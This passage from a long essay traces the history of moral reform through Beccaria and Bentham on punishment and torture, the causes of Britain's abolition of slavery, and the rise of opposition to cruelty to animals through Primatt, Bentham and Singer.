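Beccaria opposed the death penalty except where a prisoner was powerful enough to threaten the state. He proposed replacing it with "perpetual slavery", which meant chains, an iron cage and a lifetime of labour as a "beast of burden". His reasons were mainly about deterrence and had little to do with mercy. A robber, he argued, can tell himself that years of pleasure are worth one bad hour, but not that they are worth a life in chains. A convict at work also reminds the public of the punishment every day, whereas people forget an execution.

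Beccaria admitted that if all the miserable moments of such a life were collected into one, the punishment would be crueller than any other. But he argued that the convict feels them one at a time and grows used to them, whereas the spectator imagines them all at once. This argument appeals to someone who wants the most deterrence from the least suffering. But spreading misery over forty years does not by itself reduce the total, and Beccaria was guessing about how quickly people get used to chains.

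Jeremy Bentham is Karnofsky's main example of a philosopher ahead of his time. He took much from Beccaria, including the idea of judging laws by the greatest happiness of the greatest number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015). Yet he defended torture in manuscripts of the late 1770s that he never published. He defined it as causing someone violent bodily pain to make him do something, and stopping as soon as he does it. He saw this last feature as an advantage, because a judge who sets a punishment in advance may set it too high, but a torturer need never inflict more pain than the purpose requires. He also thought that locking people up until they complied, as creditors did with debtors, often caused more suffering than a short spell of torture would.

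Bentham's example was a pair of arsonists, one of whom escapes. He would put the other on the rack until the man named his friend. The case is poor even by Bentham's own standard, because he never says that the fugitive will burn anything else. Beccaria had also pointed out that a man who will falsely accuse himself will accuse others even more readily. Bentham would have allowed torture outside rare emergencies too, for housebreakers and highwaymen, but he would have exempted most people accused of crimes against the government, since a so-called traitor might be the people's best friend.

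By 1804 Bentham had a stronger case, in which criminals are torturing a hundred innocent people and a prisoner who knows where they are refuses to say. He asked why anyone should hesitate to torture one guilty man to save the hundred. His principle led him to this conclusion because he thought that pain was the only thing wrong with torture and that all pains could be weighed on one scale, so preventing a large enough pain would always justify it.

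Beccaria was less consistent than Bentham. He combined arguments from utility with the idea of a social contract in which citizens give up only a small part of their liberty, so the state has no right to do certain things to them. Bentham thought the contract was a fiction. In rejecting it, he also gave up the part of Beccaria's thinking that could have ruled out torture altogether. Although Bentham was the more systematic thinker, he ended up further from the later consensus that torture is always wrong. Not everyone shares that consensus. When Amnesty International surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries in 2014, 36% said that torture could sometimes be justified to protect the public.

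The Panopticon, Bentham's design for a prison, came from the same principle. The cells run around the edge of a circular building, and an inspector sits in the middle. The prisoners can't see whether he is watching, so they have to behave as if he always is. Since Bentham regarded all punishment as an evil, he wanted the least that would work, and near-certain detection would let the authorities manage with fewer whips and chains. The design was also cheap, because one man could watch hundreds. Bentham wanted a contractor to run the prison for profit and to pay a penalty if too many inmates died. The government backed the plan in 1794 but never built the prison, and in 1812 it paid him £23,000 in compensation.

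Convicts might well have preferred the Panopticon to the rat-infested prison ships on the Thames that it was meant to replace. But the surveillance troubles many modern readers. Michel Foucault argued that when states stopped attacking prisoners' bodies, they adopted more insidious kinds of control. Bentham could count the loss of privacy as a harm only as far as it made people unhappy, and he expected surveillance to do good. In 1797 he wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave." He was writing about paupers, whom he planned to house and put to work although they had committed no crime.

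## Did religion, feeling or philosophy turn Britain against slavery?

In the later eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other nation's ships. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Campaigners credited religion and humanity, but many historians have since looked for explanations in economics and politics.

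### Before there was a movement

For most of recorded history, slavery was ordinary. The historian Christopher Brown told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that it never took much insight to see the moral problem. People kept inventing justifications for slavery, which suggests that somebody kept raising doubts. Aristotle claimed that some people are slaves by nature. Roman jurists admitted that slavery was contrary to natural law but accepted it as the custom of nations. Medieval Christians and Muslims generally thought it wrong to enslave members of their own faith, but enslaved other people.

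Brown knows of no organized movement before the eighteenth century to abolish slavery everywhere. Earlier critics objected to particular practices. In the mid-sixteenth century, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered, and the crown set some limits. Yet Las Casas had earlier suggested importing African slaves to spare the Native Americans, a proposal he later regretted.

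Even people who had been slaves did not always turn against slavery. Eltis, in *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run*, gives the example of the Earl of Inchiquin, whom Barbary pirates enslaved while he was sailing to Jamaica to become its governor. He eventually took up the post and governed a slave colony. James Irving, a slave-ship captain, was shipwrecked and enslaved in Africa, and took command of another slaving voyage after he was ransomed. Both men presumably objected only to their own enslavement. Eltis also finds that many British and American owners named their slave ships *Liberty*, apparently without irony.

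### Quakers and evangelicals

The Germantown petition of 1688 changed nothing, but Quaker critics of slavery kept pressing their own community. Benjamin Lay, the most theatrical of them, had seen slavery in Barbados. In 1738 he went to the Quakers' yearly meeting with a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red juice. He told the slaveholders that God would see their crime as no different from stabbing a man through the heart, then ran a sword through the book and spattered the people near him. The Quakers disowned him. John Woolman took a gentler approach. As a young clerk in New Jersey he had written out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman, and it troubled him afterwards. He spent years visiting slaveholding Quakers at home to persuade them to give up slaveholding, and he insisted on paying the enslaved people who waited on him.

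In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it resolved to disown those who still kept them. Brown points to several features of Quaker life that helped. Quakers had no clergy who could declare critics of slavery unorthodox. They were pacifists, and slavery depended on violence. By mid-century many also feared that they had become worldly, and giving up slaves was a way to recover their distinctness.

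But Quakers in Barbados read the same Bible as Quakers in Philadelphia and never became significant abolitionists. Unlike a sugar planter, a Philadelphia Quaker could condemn slavery without condemning his whole economy, because slaves were usually 5 or 10% of the population in the northern colonies and white people there did the same kinds of work.

The schoolteacher Anthony Benezet took the argument to people who weren't Quakers by sending pamphlets all over the colonies and England. Brown thinks these pamphlets became the template for most antislavery writing over the next two decades. London Quakers had little to lose by agreeing with Benezet, but for years they refused to lobby Parliament, to avoid attracting attention. In 1783 they finally submitted a petition against the slave trade, signed by 273 of them. MPs dismissed it, but most founders of the Society for Effecting the Abolition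 of the Slave Trade, formed in 1787, were Quakers.

Their most useful allies were evangelicals, Protestants who stressed personal conversion. Many evangelicals resented planters who kept missionaries away from slaves. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, drew on Benezet when he attacked slavery in 1774. The MP William Wilberforce took up the cause in Parliament soon after his conversion. But George Whitefield, the most famous evangelical preacher of the age, had campaigned to legalize slavery in Georgia and owned slaves there.

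Christianity by itself explains rather little of Britain's turn against slavery. Christians had held slaves for most of their history, and the Jesuits were the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas. Eltis describes a Portuguese captain who was drifting towards rocks in 1743 with a full cargo of captives. He promised Saint Anthony a church in return for a good wind. The wind came, and he delivered the captives to Rio de Janeiro and built the church.

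### Sympathy on both sides

Abolitionists worked hard to make people feel for the enslaved. The poet William Cowper mocked readers who pitied Africans but wondered how they could "do without sugar and rum". The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The campaign's best-known image, a diagram of people packed between the decks of the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes*, began in Plymouth. According to Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, the town's committee based the diagram on a description from parliamentary hearings. The London committee soon copied it.

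Slavery's defenders appealed to sympathy too. Dumas (2012), in *Defending the Slave Trade and Slavery in Britain*, describes a 1789 play, *The Benevolent Planters*, in which kind owners reunite two lovers separated by the slave trade. The grateful hero declares that under such masters "slavery is but a name". In one popular song, a carefree slave plays his banjo and pities his anxious master. But only 5 to 10% of the hundreds of poems about slavery in this period condoned it.

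An audience that wept for the reunited lovers might conclude that the slaves needed better masters rather than freedom. To rule that out, abolitionists needed facts about ships and plantations, and Thomas Clarkson supplied many of them. He came to the subject through a philosophical exercise, and the feeling followed. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will, and read Benezet to prepare. He won, and on the road to London it struck him that if the essay was true, somebody ought to do something. He spent years interviewing sailors and collecting shackles and thumbscrews to show to audiences.

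### Cugoano and Equiano

Black abolitionists in London testified to what they had suffered and also made some of the movement's best arguments. Quobna Ottobah Cugoano was kidnapped at thirteen in what is now Ghana and enslaved in Grenada before he gained his freedom in England. In 1787, when the London committee was asking only for an end to the slave trade, he called for the immediate abolition of slavery.

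Olsthoorn (2024), in *After Abolition*, finds that Cugoano identified two basic wrongs in slavery. One is robbery, because enslavers take the natural liberty of innocent people. The other is dehumanization, because owners trade people like goods, value them less because they are black, and work them like animals. Cugoano said that all the estates in the West Indies would not be enough to buy one person who could set his own price. Olsthoorn compares this with Kant's claim that human beings have a dignity above any price. On this account, a kind owner does not solve the problem, since he can still sell a woman's children.

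Cugoano's proposals have disappointed modern readers. He thought a state could justly enslave serious criminals, and he wanted freed people to work for their former owners, without cruelty, until they had served seven years in total, including their time in slavery. Someone enslaved for two years would owe five more, and someone enslaved for ten would owe none. He took the model from the law of Moses.

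Olaudah Equiano bought his freedom in 1766 and published his *Interesting Narrative* in 1789. When racists cited the supposed vices of slaves as evidence that Africans were inferior, Equiano replied that slavery itself deprives people of "half their virtue". He also told manufacturers that they would sell far more British goods to free Africans than they ever could through the slave trade. Two records give his birthplace as Carolina, so historians disagree about whether he remembered Africa and the Atlantic crossing, but neither argument depends on where he was born. He too had changed his mind about slavery, having helped to buy slaves for a plantation in Central America in the 1770s, when he was already free.

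### What the philosophers contributed

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu rejected the standard justifications of slavery. He argued that a captor who has time to enslave a prisoner did not have to kill him, so sparing the prisoner's life gives the captor no right to his labour. Nobody can really sell himself, because the price would pass to his new owner along with everything else he has, and a man who cannot sell himself cannot sell his unborn children either. Brown thinks the book was crucial to antislavery thought outside the Quakers because it left slaveholders with little to say except that slavery made them rich. But Montesquieu thought slavery less unreasonable in hot countries, where he believed that only fear would make people work.

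Francis Hutcheson, a Glasgow professor who wrote of "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers" long before Bentham, argued that everyone originally owns his own liberty, so anyone who buys a captive must prove that the captive justly lost it. Slave merchants could almost never do so. Yet Hutcheson also recommended perpetual slavery for British vagrants who refused to work. His student Adam Smith wrote that Africans often had a nobility their masters could scarcely imagine, and that slave labour was the most expensive kind because a slave has no reason to work hard. James Beattie of Aberdeen attacked Hume's claim that Africans were naturally inferior, arguing that Europeans had once been as poor and unlettered, and that nobody can judge a people's talents by what they achieve while enslaved.

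These philosophers did better than most educated people of their time, but they did not share a theory, and Beattie belonged to a school that defended common sense against philosophical systems. The Germantown Quakers had reached the same conclusion sixty years before Montesquieu published. The philosophers did supply reformers with arguments. Benezet quoted Montesquieu and Hutcheson in his pamphlets.

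### Bentham's slow emancipation

In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham starts from the claim that no free person wants to become a slave and every slave wants to be free. He therefore thinks it absurd to calculate that slaves must be happy. He then argues that because one master may own hundreds of people, the slaves' gain from freedom must exceed the master's loss. He concedes that the good and evil might be nearly equal if every master had only one slave. Cugoano would have condemned that arrangement as robbery whatever the balance of good and evil.

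Bentham also argued that free workers produce more. He thought slaves hide their abilities because working harder only leads their masters to demand more, and do not save because someone may take their savings. His claim about productivity turned out to be largely wrong on the sugar islands. Planters had warned that freed people would not keep the plantations going, and Brown thinks they were mostly right. The argument from numbers does not depend on the economic one, but Bentham had hoped to show that almost everybody would gain.

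He opposed sudden emancipation, which he feared might do a thousand times more harm than good. He preferred to let slaves buy their freedom by agreement, to free them when an owner died without direct heirs, and perhaps to free a tenth by lot whenever an estate changed hands. The lottery alone would have been very slow. If estates changed hands every twenty-five years, about 53% (0.9⁶) of the original slaves or their descendants would still have been enslaved after six successions, or 150 years. Cugoano's plan would have freed everyone within seven years. Gradualism was common at the time, and Edmund Burke had drafted a gradual plan in 1780.

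Paul Kelly and Douglas Long have criticized Bentham for weighing the security of slaveholders' property against the freedom of the people they held. According to Butterflies and Wheels' *Did he though?*, the Bentham scholar Frederick Rosen defends him by arguing that he favoured delaying emancipation to protect the slaves, who would need a livelihood and might otherwise end up worse off under their former masters. Rosen also cites a letter Bentham published in June 1789, opposing any compensation for slave traders. "Is it worse to steal handkerchiefs and snuff-boxes than to steal men?" Bentham asked, in a passage quoted on Butterflies and Wheels.

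The letter answers the charge that Bentham was indifferent to the slave trade. Rosen is less convincing on slavery itself. In the *Civil Code*, Bentham does worry about putting people in situations they are unprepared for, but he says nothing about land or wages for the freed. He wants emancipation to benefit the master, and he designs the inheritance rules so that no heir will be disappointed. Bentham was right about slavery but not especially early. More than ten thousand people in Manchester had signed a petition against the slave trade the year before his letter appeared.

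### The case for slavery

Defenders of slavery appealed first to the national interest. They said the trade enriched Britain and trained sailors for the navy, and that the French would take it over if Britain gave it up. Clarkson went through ships' muster rolls and found that sailors died at a very high rate on slaving voyages. Other defenders said that a planter would look after his slaves because his wealth was tied up in them. But on most of the sugar islands, deaths exceeded births, and planters bought replacements.

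Defenders of slavery also used scripture. Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring nations, and Jesus never told anyone to free a slave. Noah had cursed Ham's son, and some writers claimed that Africans were descended from Ham. In a poem that Dumas quotes, written for slaves to hear, they were told that they had been worse off in Africa and had worshipped the devil there. James Boswell, Samuel Johnson's biographer, also put the biblical case into verse. An abolitionist could quote the golden rule in reply, but a defender could say that it only required him to treat his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were one.

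Eltis uses the golden rule to measure how far opinion had moved. In 1700 the Boston judge Samuel Sewall argued that New Englanders who hated the enslavement of their own people in North Africa should not enslave Africans, but he lost the public argument. In 1792 the politician Charles James Fox asked MPs how they would react if French democrats sold aristocrats to a Bristol ship bound for Jamaica. This time defenders of slavery answered with economics and the claim that Africans were better off in the Caribbean. Eltis thinks that people who claim Africans were better off have accepted the golden rule, since they are claiming to do the slave a favour.

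### Who signed the petitions

In 1788 Manchester, a town of about 49,000 people, sent Parliament a petition with 10,639 signatures, and about a hundred other petitions arrived in the same campaign. Parliament received 519 petitions in 1792. Oldfield (1998), in *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery*, puts the number of signatures that year at 400,000, including about 20,000 from Manchester. If nobody signed twice, perhaps one British man in six had signed. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, credits a close network of trusted correspondents who organized the early campaign from London and the provinces.

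Fire and routine clearances destroyed almost all the petitions, but one from Manchester in 1806, with 2,348 names, survives. Makovi (2018), in *Structural Avenues for Mobilization*, looked up the names in a trade directory that listed the addresses and jobs of more than 10,000 residents, and found exact matches for about half. She compared the signers with random samples from the directory. Signers clustered in families and around the inns where travelling merchants lodged and people read newspapers and argued about politics, which suggests that they did not decide independently. She found no clear pattern by occupation.

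Economic interest therefore seems a poor guide to who signed. Manchester spun slave-grown cotton and sold cloth to slave traders, and critics accused its petitioners of cutting down the tree they sat in. But the directory leaves out most of the poor, and the 1806 petition was much smaller than the earlier ones, so its signers may not resemble the 20,000 who signed in 1792.

By 1792 opposition to the slave trade was close to commonsense morality in much of Britain, and it required little sacrifice from most people. Brown illustrates this by imagining a canvasser asking people in Nottingham, where hardly anyone owned a slave, whether they were for or against slavery. But Clarkson estimated that at least 300,000 people gave up sugar. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled. When Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, there was no mass petitioning campaign.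 A short-lived government had come to power for other reasons, and abolition was one of the few things its members agreed on.

### Rebellion

Enslaved people had always run away and rebelled, and Brown counts this as antislavery too. Colonial governments used terror to suppress it. In August 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, the richest colony in the Caribbean, began a revolt that their enemies could not put down. French officials there freed them in 1793, and the government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies the next year. Napoleon sent an army to regain control in 1802. The former slaves defeated it, and in 1804 they founded Haiti.

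At first the revolt hurt the British campaign, because opponents could associate abolition with massacre and the French Revolution. Later it gave slaveholders a reason to fear new arrivals from Africa. *Edward Long's observations on Jamaican slavery and British slave trade abolition* (Morgan, 2024) describes an 1804 letter in which Long, a Jamaican planter and a leading defender of the slave trade, accepted that it could end for the sake of Jamaica's security. In the last days of 1831 tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities executed more than three hundred. Within two years Parliament voted for emancipation, with £20 million in compensation that went entirely to slaveholders.

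Eltis thinks that without such resistance, abolition would probably not have happened when it did. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has since made resistance central to her theory of how societies correct their moral errors. But resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because slaves had rebelled for thousands of years without persuading their owners that slavery was wrong.

### Why the 1780s?

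Brown (2006), in *Moral Capital*, argues that antislavery feeling became a movement only when the American Revolution made it politically useful. American colonists who objected to British taxes began to appeal to natural rights, and Benezet and others asked about the rights of Africans. British writers mocked slaveholders for demanding liberty, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly any of the people trading these accusations wanted to free anyone, but they made slavery something people could be blamed for rather than a fact of life. Opposing it could now show that a person or nation was virtuous. After Britain lost the war in 1783, many of its elite felt that the empire had gone wrong and wanted evidence of its moral worth.

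This explains the timing better than the spread of ideas does, since natural rights had been familiar for centuries. Makovi objects that wounded national pride hardly appears in the abolitionists' propaganda or even in their private letters, and that Brown does not explain why some people signed and others did not. Brown could answer that people rarely admit to wanting moral credit, but that would make his claim harder to test. His explanation is better supported for the politicians who traded accusations in public than for a Manchester shopkeeper.

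The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution. He thought that by 1807 the Caribbean colonies were in decline and the new industrialists no longer needed them. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher replied that slavery was still profitable and the plantations were still growing, so abolition was closer to economic suicide.

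Most specialists now agree with Drescher that slavery was still profitable when Britain turned against it. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But even if Williams was wrong that slavery was in economic decline, he could still be right that economic interests mattered. Philadelphia Quakers and Nottingham shopkeepers found it easier to oppose slavery than planters did. Brown thinks historians have not settled how abolition was connected with industrialization.

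### Was abolition likely?

Brown told Wiblin that abolition was "not only not inevitable" but "very unlikely", given the state of the world in 1750. He thought a movement was unlikely to start, but that once campaigners were organized and slavery was a permanent political issue, some sort of victory became much more probable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that moral progress is not automatic. If slavery could have survived into the industrial age, a society could also entrench other bad values for a very long time.

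Many readers find this hard to believe. They point out that wealth, education and wider voting rights have changed moral attitudes in many countries, and that every state has now outlawed slavery. The Reform Act of 1832, which Parliament passed for other reasons, brought in MPs who were much friendlier to emancipation. Eltis thinks Europeans had been growing more sensitive to cruelty since the late Middle Ages, and slowly widening the group of people they considered ineligible for slavery. The Dutch abolished slavery with little popular pressure, which suggests that other countries did not need a British-style movement.

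But these countries are not independent cases, because Britain spent much of the nineteenth century pressing others to give up the slave trade. Brown also doubts that wealth makes people kind, since Rome was rich and the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He does not think machines would have made slavery pointless either, because Romans used slaves as clerks and administrators, and owners everywhere have used them for sex and display.

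An event that is unlikely in any one decade can still be likely in the long run. If an effective antislavery movement had a 5% chance of starting each decade, the chance of at least one starting in the 250 years after 1750 would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. But at that rate, the chance of none starting in the previous 3,000 years would be less than one in a million. Someone who thinks abolition would have come anyway therefore has to explain what raised the odds in modern times. Cheap print and representative government are the best candidates, though the United States had plenty of both while slavery was still legal there.

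Adam Smith, who hated slavery, did not see abolition coming. In the 1760s he told his students that slavery would probably never end everywhere, because people love to dominate others and because in free countries the masters make the laws. Masters did make the laws in Jamaica and Virginia, but they had much less control over the Parliament in London, where they had powerful friends but most members owned no slaves.

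## Who first objected to cruelty to animals?

More than two thousand years before Bentham, Jains and Buddhists in India taught people not to harm animals, and some Greek philosophers agreed. Utilitarians often cite opposition to animal cruelty as evidence for their theory, because Bentham wrote the best-known sentence in its favour. The abolitionist MP William Wilberforce also supported a failed bill against bull-baiting in 1802 and helped to found a society for the protection of animals in 1824.

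### Greek arguments against eating meat

Plutarch argued in *De esu carnium I*, an essay on eating meat written around AD 100, that the first people to eat meat had an excuse, because they were starving and ate mud and bark when they could get nothing else. His contemporaries had plenty of grain and fruit, and killed animals because they liked the taste. He imagined an animal pleading that it did not mind dying to feed a hungry man, but objected to dying just to give him a better dinner. To people who said eating meat was natural, he replied that humans have no talons or beaks, and invited them to kill an ox with their teeth. This last argument is poor, since it is just as natural for humans to make knives.

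Plutarch recognised that people notice offences against custom more than offences against nature. The Athenians had punished a man for flaying a live ram, but Plutarch thought that killing an animal was no less serious. In *De esu carnium II*, he admitted that it is hard to argue with bellies, which have no ears. He seems to have gone on eating meat himself, and elsewhere excused it as a habit that had become second nature.

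In the third century Porphyry answered the Stoics, who held that we owe justice only to rational beings. They said that if we owed it to animals too, we would have to choose between constant injustice and a life without food or labour. Sirkel (2021), in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals*, explains that Porphyry rejected their idea of justice because he thought they confused justice with love of humanity. He believed a just person avoids harming anything that does him no harm. Animals feel distress, so we can injure them in a way that we cannot injure plants, and since people can live well without meat, they don't face the choice the Stoics described. Marechal (2024), in *Porphyry on the Value of Nonhuman Animals*, reads Porphyry as also arguing that animals have aims we can frustrate, because they can sense what is good or bad for them.

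This is close to the view Bentham took fifteen centuries later, but Porphyry did not seek general reform. He recommended a meatless diet only to philosophers, partly because he thought rich food distracted them from contemplation.

### Two early laws

In 1635 the Irish Parliament banned ploughing by the tail and pulling wool off live sheep. Some farmers in Ulster tied a short plough directly to a horse's tail, because it was cheaper than a harness and because the pain made the horse stop when the plough hit a rock. The Act cites damage to the breed of horses as well as cruelty. RTÉ's *How Ireland produced the world's first animal anti-cruelty laws in 1635* suggests that the Act may have had more to do with English oppression than with animal welfare. The fines also raised money. Under an earlier ban, an English official paid £100 a year for the right to collect fines and took in £870 in his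 first year.

Six years later the Massachusetts colonists adopted *The Massachusetts Body of Liberties*, a code drafted by Nathaniel Ward. Article 92 forbids "any Tirranny or Crueltie" towards animals that people keep for their use. Article 91 allows colonists to own captives taken in just wars and strangers who "are sold to us", provided they treat these people as the law of Moses requires. Protecting oxen while permitting slavery is a counterexample to the idea that moral circles always grow outwards from the people most like us.

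### Descartes and Kant

In 1637 René Descartes argued that animals are machines made by God. He proposed two tests for telling a machine from a being with a mind. A machine might utter words, but it could not arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. It might do a few things better than we do, but it would fail at others because it lacked general reason. He thought animals failed both tests. In 1649 he told the Cambridge philosopher Henry More that this view was kind to people, since it cleared them of any crime when they ate meat. In the same letter he granted that animals have sensation so far as it depends on bodily organs, so scholars disagree about whether he thought they felt pain. His tests could not show whether animals feel pain, because a creature that cannot hold a conversation might still suffer.

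Descartes also set out his view in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, whose wife, Margaret Cavendish, was a philosopher. She replied in print in 1664, asking how anyone could know that fish do not understand water and tides better than people do. In an earlier poem, "The Hunting of the Hare", she described how dogs chased and killed a hare named Wat, then condemned men for thinking that God made other creatures for them to tyrannize. Cavendish had her own philosophical system, in which all matter has some kind of perception, so her disagreement with Descartes was not one between common sense and theory.

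Many people who opposed cruelty to animals did so for the sake of human beings. In 1751 the artist William Hogarth published four engravings about a boy called Tom Nero. He tortures a dog, grows up to beat a horse, and murders the woman who is pregnant with his child. In the last print, surgeons dissect his body while a dog eats his heart. Hogarth kept the price low so that poorer people could buy the prints.

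Kant mentioned these engravings to his students. He believed that we have duties only to beings with reason, and so none to animals. In his view, a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong, but he damages the kindly feelings he needs in dealing with people. Kant's practical advice was humane by the standards of his day. He said we should kill animals quickly, never work them beyond their strength, and never hurt them in experiments out of mere curiosity.

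Kant rightly condemns most cruelty to animals, but for the strange reason that it hardens people towards other people. If men who tortured animals turned out to be gentler with their families, he would have no objection left, and might even have to recommend the torture. His theory also makes it hard to explain why cruelty to animals should harden anyone. A man who smashes clocks for fun does not become dangerous to his neighbours. If a man who torments dogs does, it is presumably because he knows that they can feel it and has learned not to care.

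Some of Kant's followers think he misapplied his own principles. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues from Kantian premises that painful or fatal experiments on animals are wrong. In her view, when we treat our own good as worth pursuing, we do so as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and animals are such creatures too.

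### Primatt and Bentham

English clergymen had preached against cruelty to animals since at least 1675, usually from the proverb that a righteous man "regardeth the life of his beast". James Granger gave such a sermon in Oxfordshire in 1772 and reported that it caused almost universal disgust, and some people thought he was going mad.

Four years later Humphry Primatt, a retired vicar, published a whole book on the subject. CEFAW's *17th to 19th Century British Animal Welfare Theology Reader* prints a long extract. "Pain is pain," he wrote, "whether it be inflicted on man or on beast." He argued that nobody deserves credit for being born human, any more than for being born white or tall, because God decides all three. A white man has no right to enslave a black man because of his colour, he reasoned, and for the same reason a man has no right to torment a horse because of its shape. He also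 told his readers to follow the golden rule and treat a horse as they would want their master to treat them if they were horses. He expected them to object that a man could never have been a horse, and replied that a rich man isn't poor, yet the rule still requires him to imagine being so.

Bentham made his case in a footnote to a book printed in 1780 and published in 1789. Like Primatt, he compared the treatment of animals with slavery, and said that the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason for leaving it to a tormentor than the colour of a person's skin. He argued that reason and speech could not mark the boundary between creatures we may torment and those we may not, because a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby, and nobody thinks we may torture babies. Even if animals had less reason than babies, he thought the boundary should depend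 on whether a creature can suffer.

Bentham's premise was therefore not new, but he added a way to defend it without God, as part of a general theory of law. Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, describes a short manuscript in which Bentham drafted a criminal offence of "wantonly" hurting any animal, including fish and insects. He gave three reasons. One was Hogarth's, that punishing a cruel man early might stop him from going on to hurt people. Another was that cattle tormented by drovers sometimes panicked in the streets and injured passers-by. The last was the animals' own suffering.

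Bentham would still have let people use animals for food, work, medicine and scientific experiments. He thought killing them was "nothing" as long as it was quick, because animals do not know that they will die and "are never the worse for being dead". He said killing a person is different because it terrifies everyone else. Sverdlik points out that Bentham's view of killing animals is mistaken by his own standard. If pleasure is good, death harms a cow by depriving her of the pleasant years she would have had. Porphyry, who was not a utilitarian, had already described killing an animal as depriving it of something.

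Bentham could have given a better answer. Suppose a farmer kills a two-year-old steer that would have lived to fourteen. The steer loses twelve years, but in that time the farmer can raise six more steers on the same grass, killing each at two. The total amount of life is the same, and if people stopped eating beef, none of these cattle would exist. This answer works only if the animals enjoy their lives and one steer can fully replace another.

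### Which sports Parliament banned

Bills against bull-baiting failed in 1800 and 1802. In 1809 a bill to protect horses and cattle also failed, after the MP William Windham asked whether the driver, the owner or the passenger in a hurry would be punished when a coach horse was overdriven. Windham, who liked traditional sports, also said it should be called a bill for "harassing and oppressing certain classes among the lower orders".

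Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP, finally got a law against cruelty to animals through Parliament in 1822. *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treat horses, cattle or sheep, punishable by a fine of ten shillings to five pounds. MPs had laughed through much of the debate. According to RTÉ, Martin owed his concern for animals to his mother, who kept a menagerie, and to a headmaster at Harrow, who had both taught him that people who are cruel to animals go on to be cruel to humans.

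The clergyman Arthur Broome reissued Primatt's book in the year the Act passed, and in 1824 he, Martin, Wilberforce and others founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (later the RSPCA) at a London coffee house. Primatt's ideas had also reached a wider audience through Toogood's *The country clergyman's Shrovetide gift to his parishioners*, a fifteen-page tract that was in its third edition by 1792. There is more evidence here of Christian influence than of Bentham's.

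Windham had a point about class. By this time, as History Today's *A Donkey's Day in Court* explains, hunting and shooting increasingly belonged to the gentry, while cockfighting and bull-baiting were sports of the urban working class. Parliament banned baiting and cockfighting in 1835 but did not ban hunting foxes with dogs in England and Wales until 2004. Martin himself enjoyed hunting and shot birds, according to Sentient Media. At the new society's first meeting, its chairman said the society hoped to make the lower orders "think and act like those of a superior class".

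Enforcement added to the bias. A witness had to complain on oath to a magistrate, and it was much easier to see a carter whipping his horse in the street than a gentleman mistreating one in his stable. Anderson (2016) lists class bias among the disadvantages of relying on private prosecution, along with threats of violence and the difficulty of getting onto private property. To some extent Parliament had condemned other people's cruelty while keeping its own, though later laws partly addressed Windham's question. From 1849 the courts could punish a master who had ordered the cruelty as well as the servant who carried it out.

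### Singer and the factory farm

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer goes further than Bentham. He starts from the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which we should give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. This doesn't require us to treat all animals alike, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, but some harder blow would hurt the horse just as much, and Singer thinks it would be just as wrong to strike that blow without a good reason. He calls it speciesism to give a pain less weight because of the species of the animal that feels it, and compares this to racism. He concludes that most people should stop eating meat from factory farms, since the animals lose nearly everything that matters to them for the sake of a taste people could do without.

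Farmers now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Estimates for farmed fish range from about 80 billion to 170 billion a year. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that 99% of farmed animals in the United States live in factory farms, where many hens and pigs spend their lives in cages or crowded sheds.

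Many people who buy these products say they disapprove of how the animals are treated. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of EU respondents wanted better protection for farmed animals in their country. In 2017 the Sentience Institute found that 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses, although only about one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan. The 47% figure is doubtful, because when the research group Rethink Priorities later asked Americans to think through the question first, fewer than one in five supported closing slaughterhouses.

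Votes are probably a better guide, because they have consequences. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters backed a law requiring more space for hens, pigs and calves. But 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on intensive farming in 2022, and Denver voted by a wide margin against closing the city's slaughterhouse in 2024. Most people seem to think we may eat animals but should not make them suffer much. Bentham held roughly this view in 1780, though most of the meat people buy today does not meet his standard.

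Defenders of commonsense morality can reply that it is right to put humans first. Some argue that people have more to lose than a chicken because they have plans and relationships that a chicken cannot have. Singer accepts this argument about killing but not about pain, and the argument does not explain why we put a newborn baby ahead of a pig. Others, including the philosopher Bernard Williams, think we may favour our own species simply because it is ours, much as a mother may favour her own child. Singer would answer that racists say the same about their race. A defender can reply that we have independent reasons to think racial loyalty is corrupt, and that almost nobody can sincerely regard a baby and a pig as equals.

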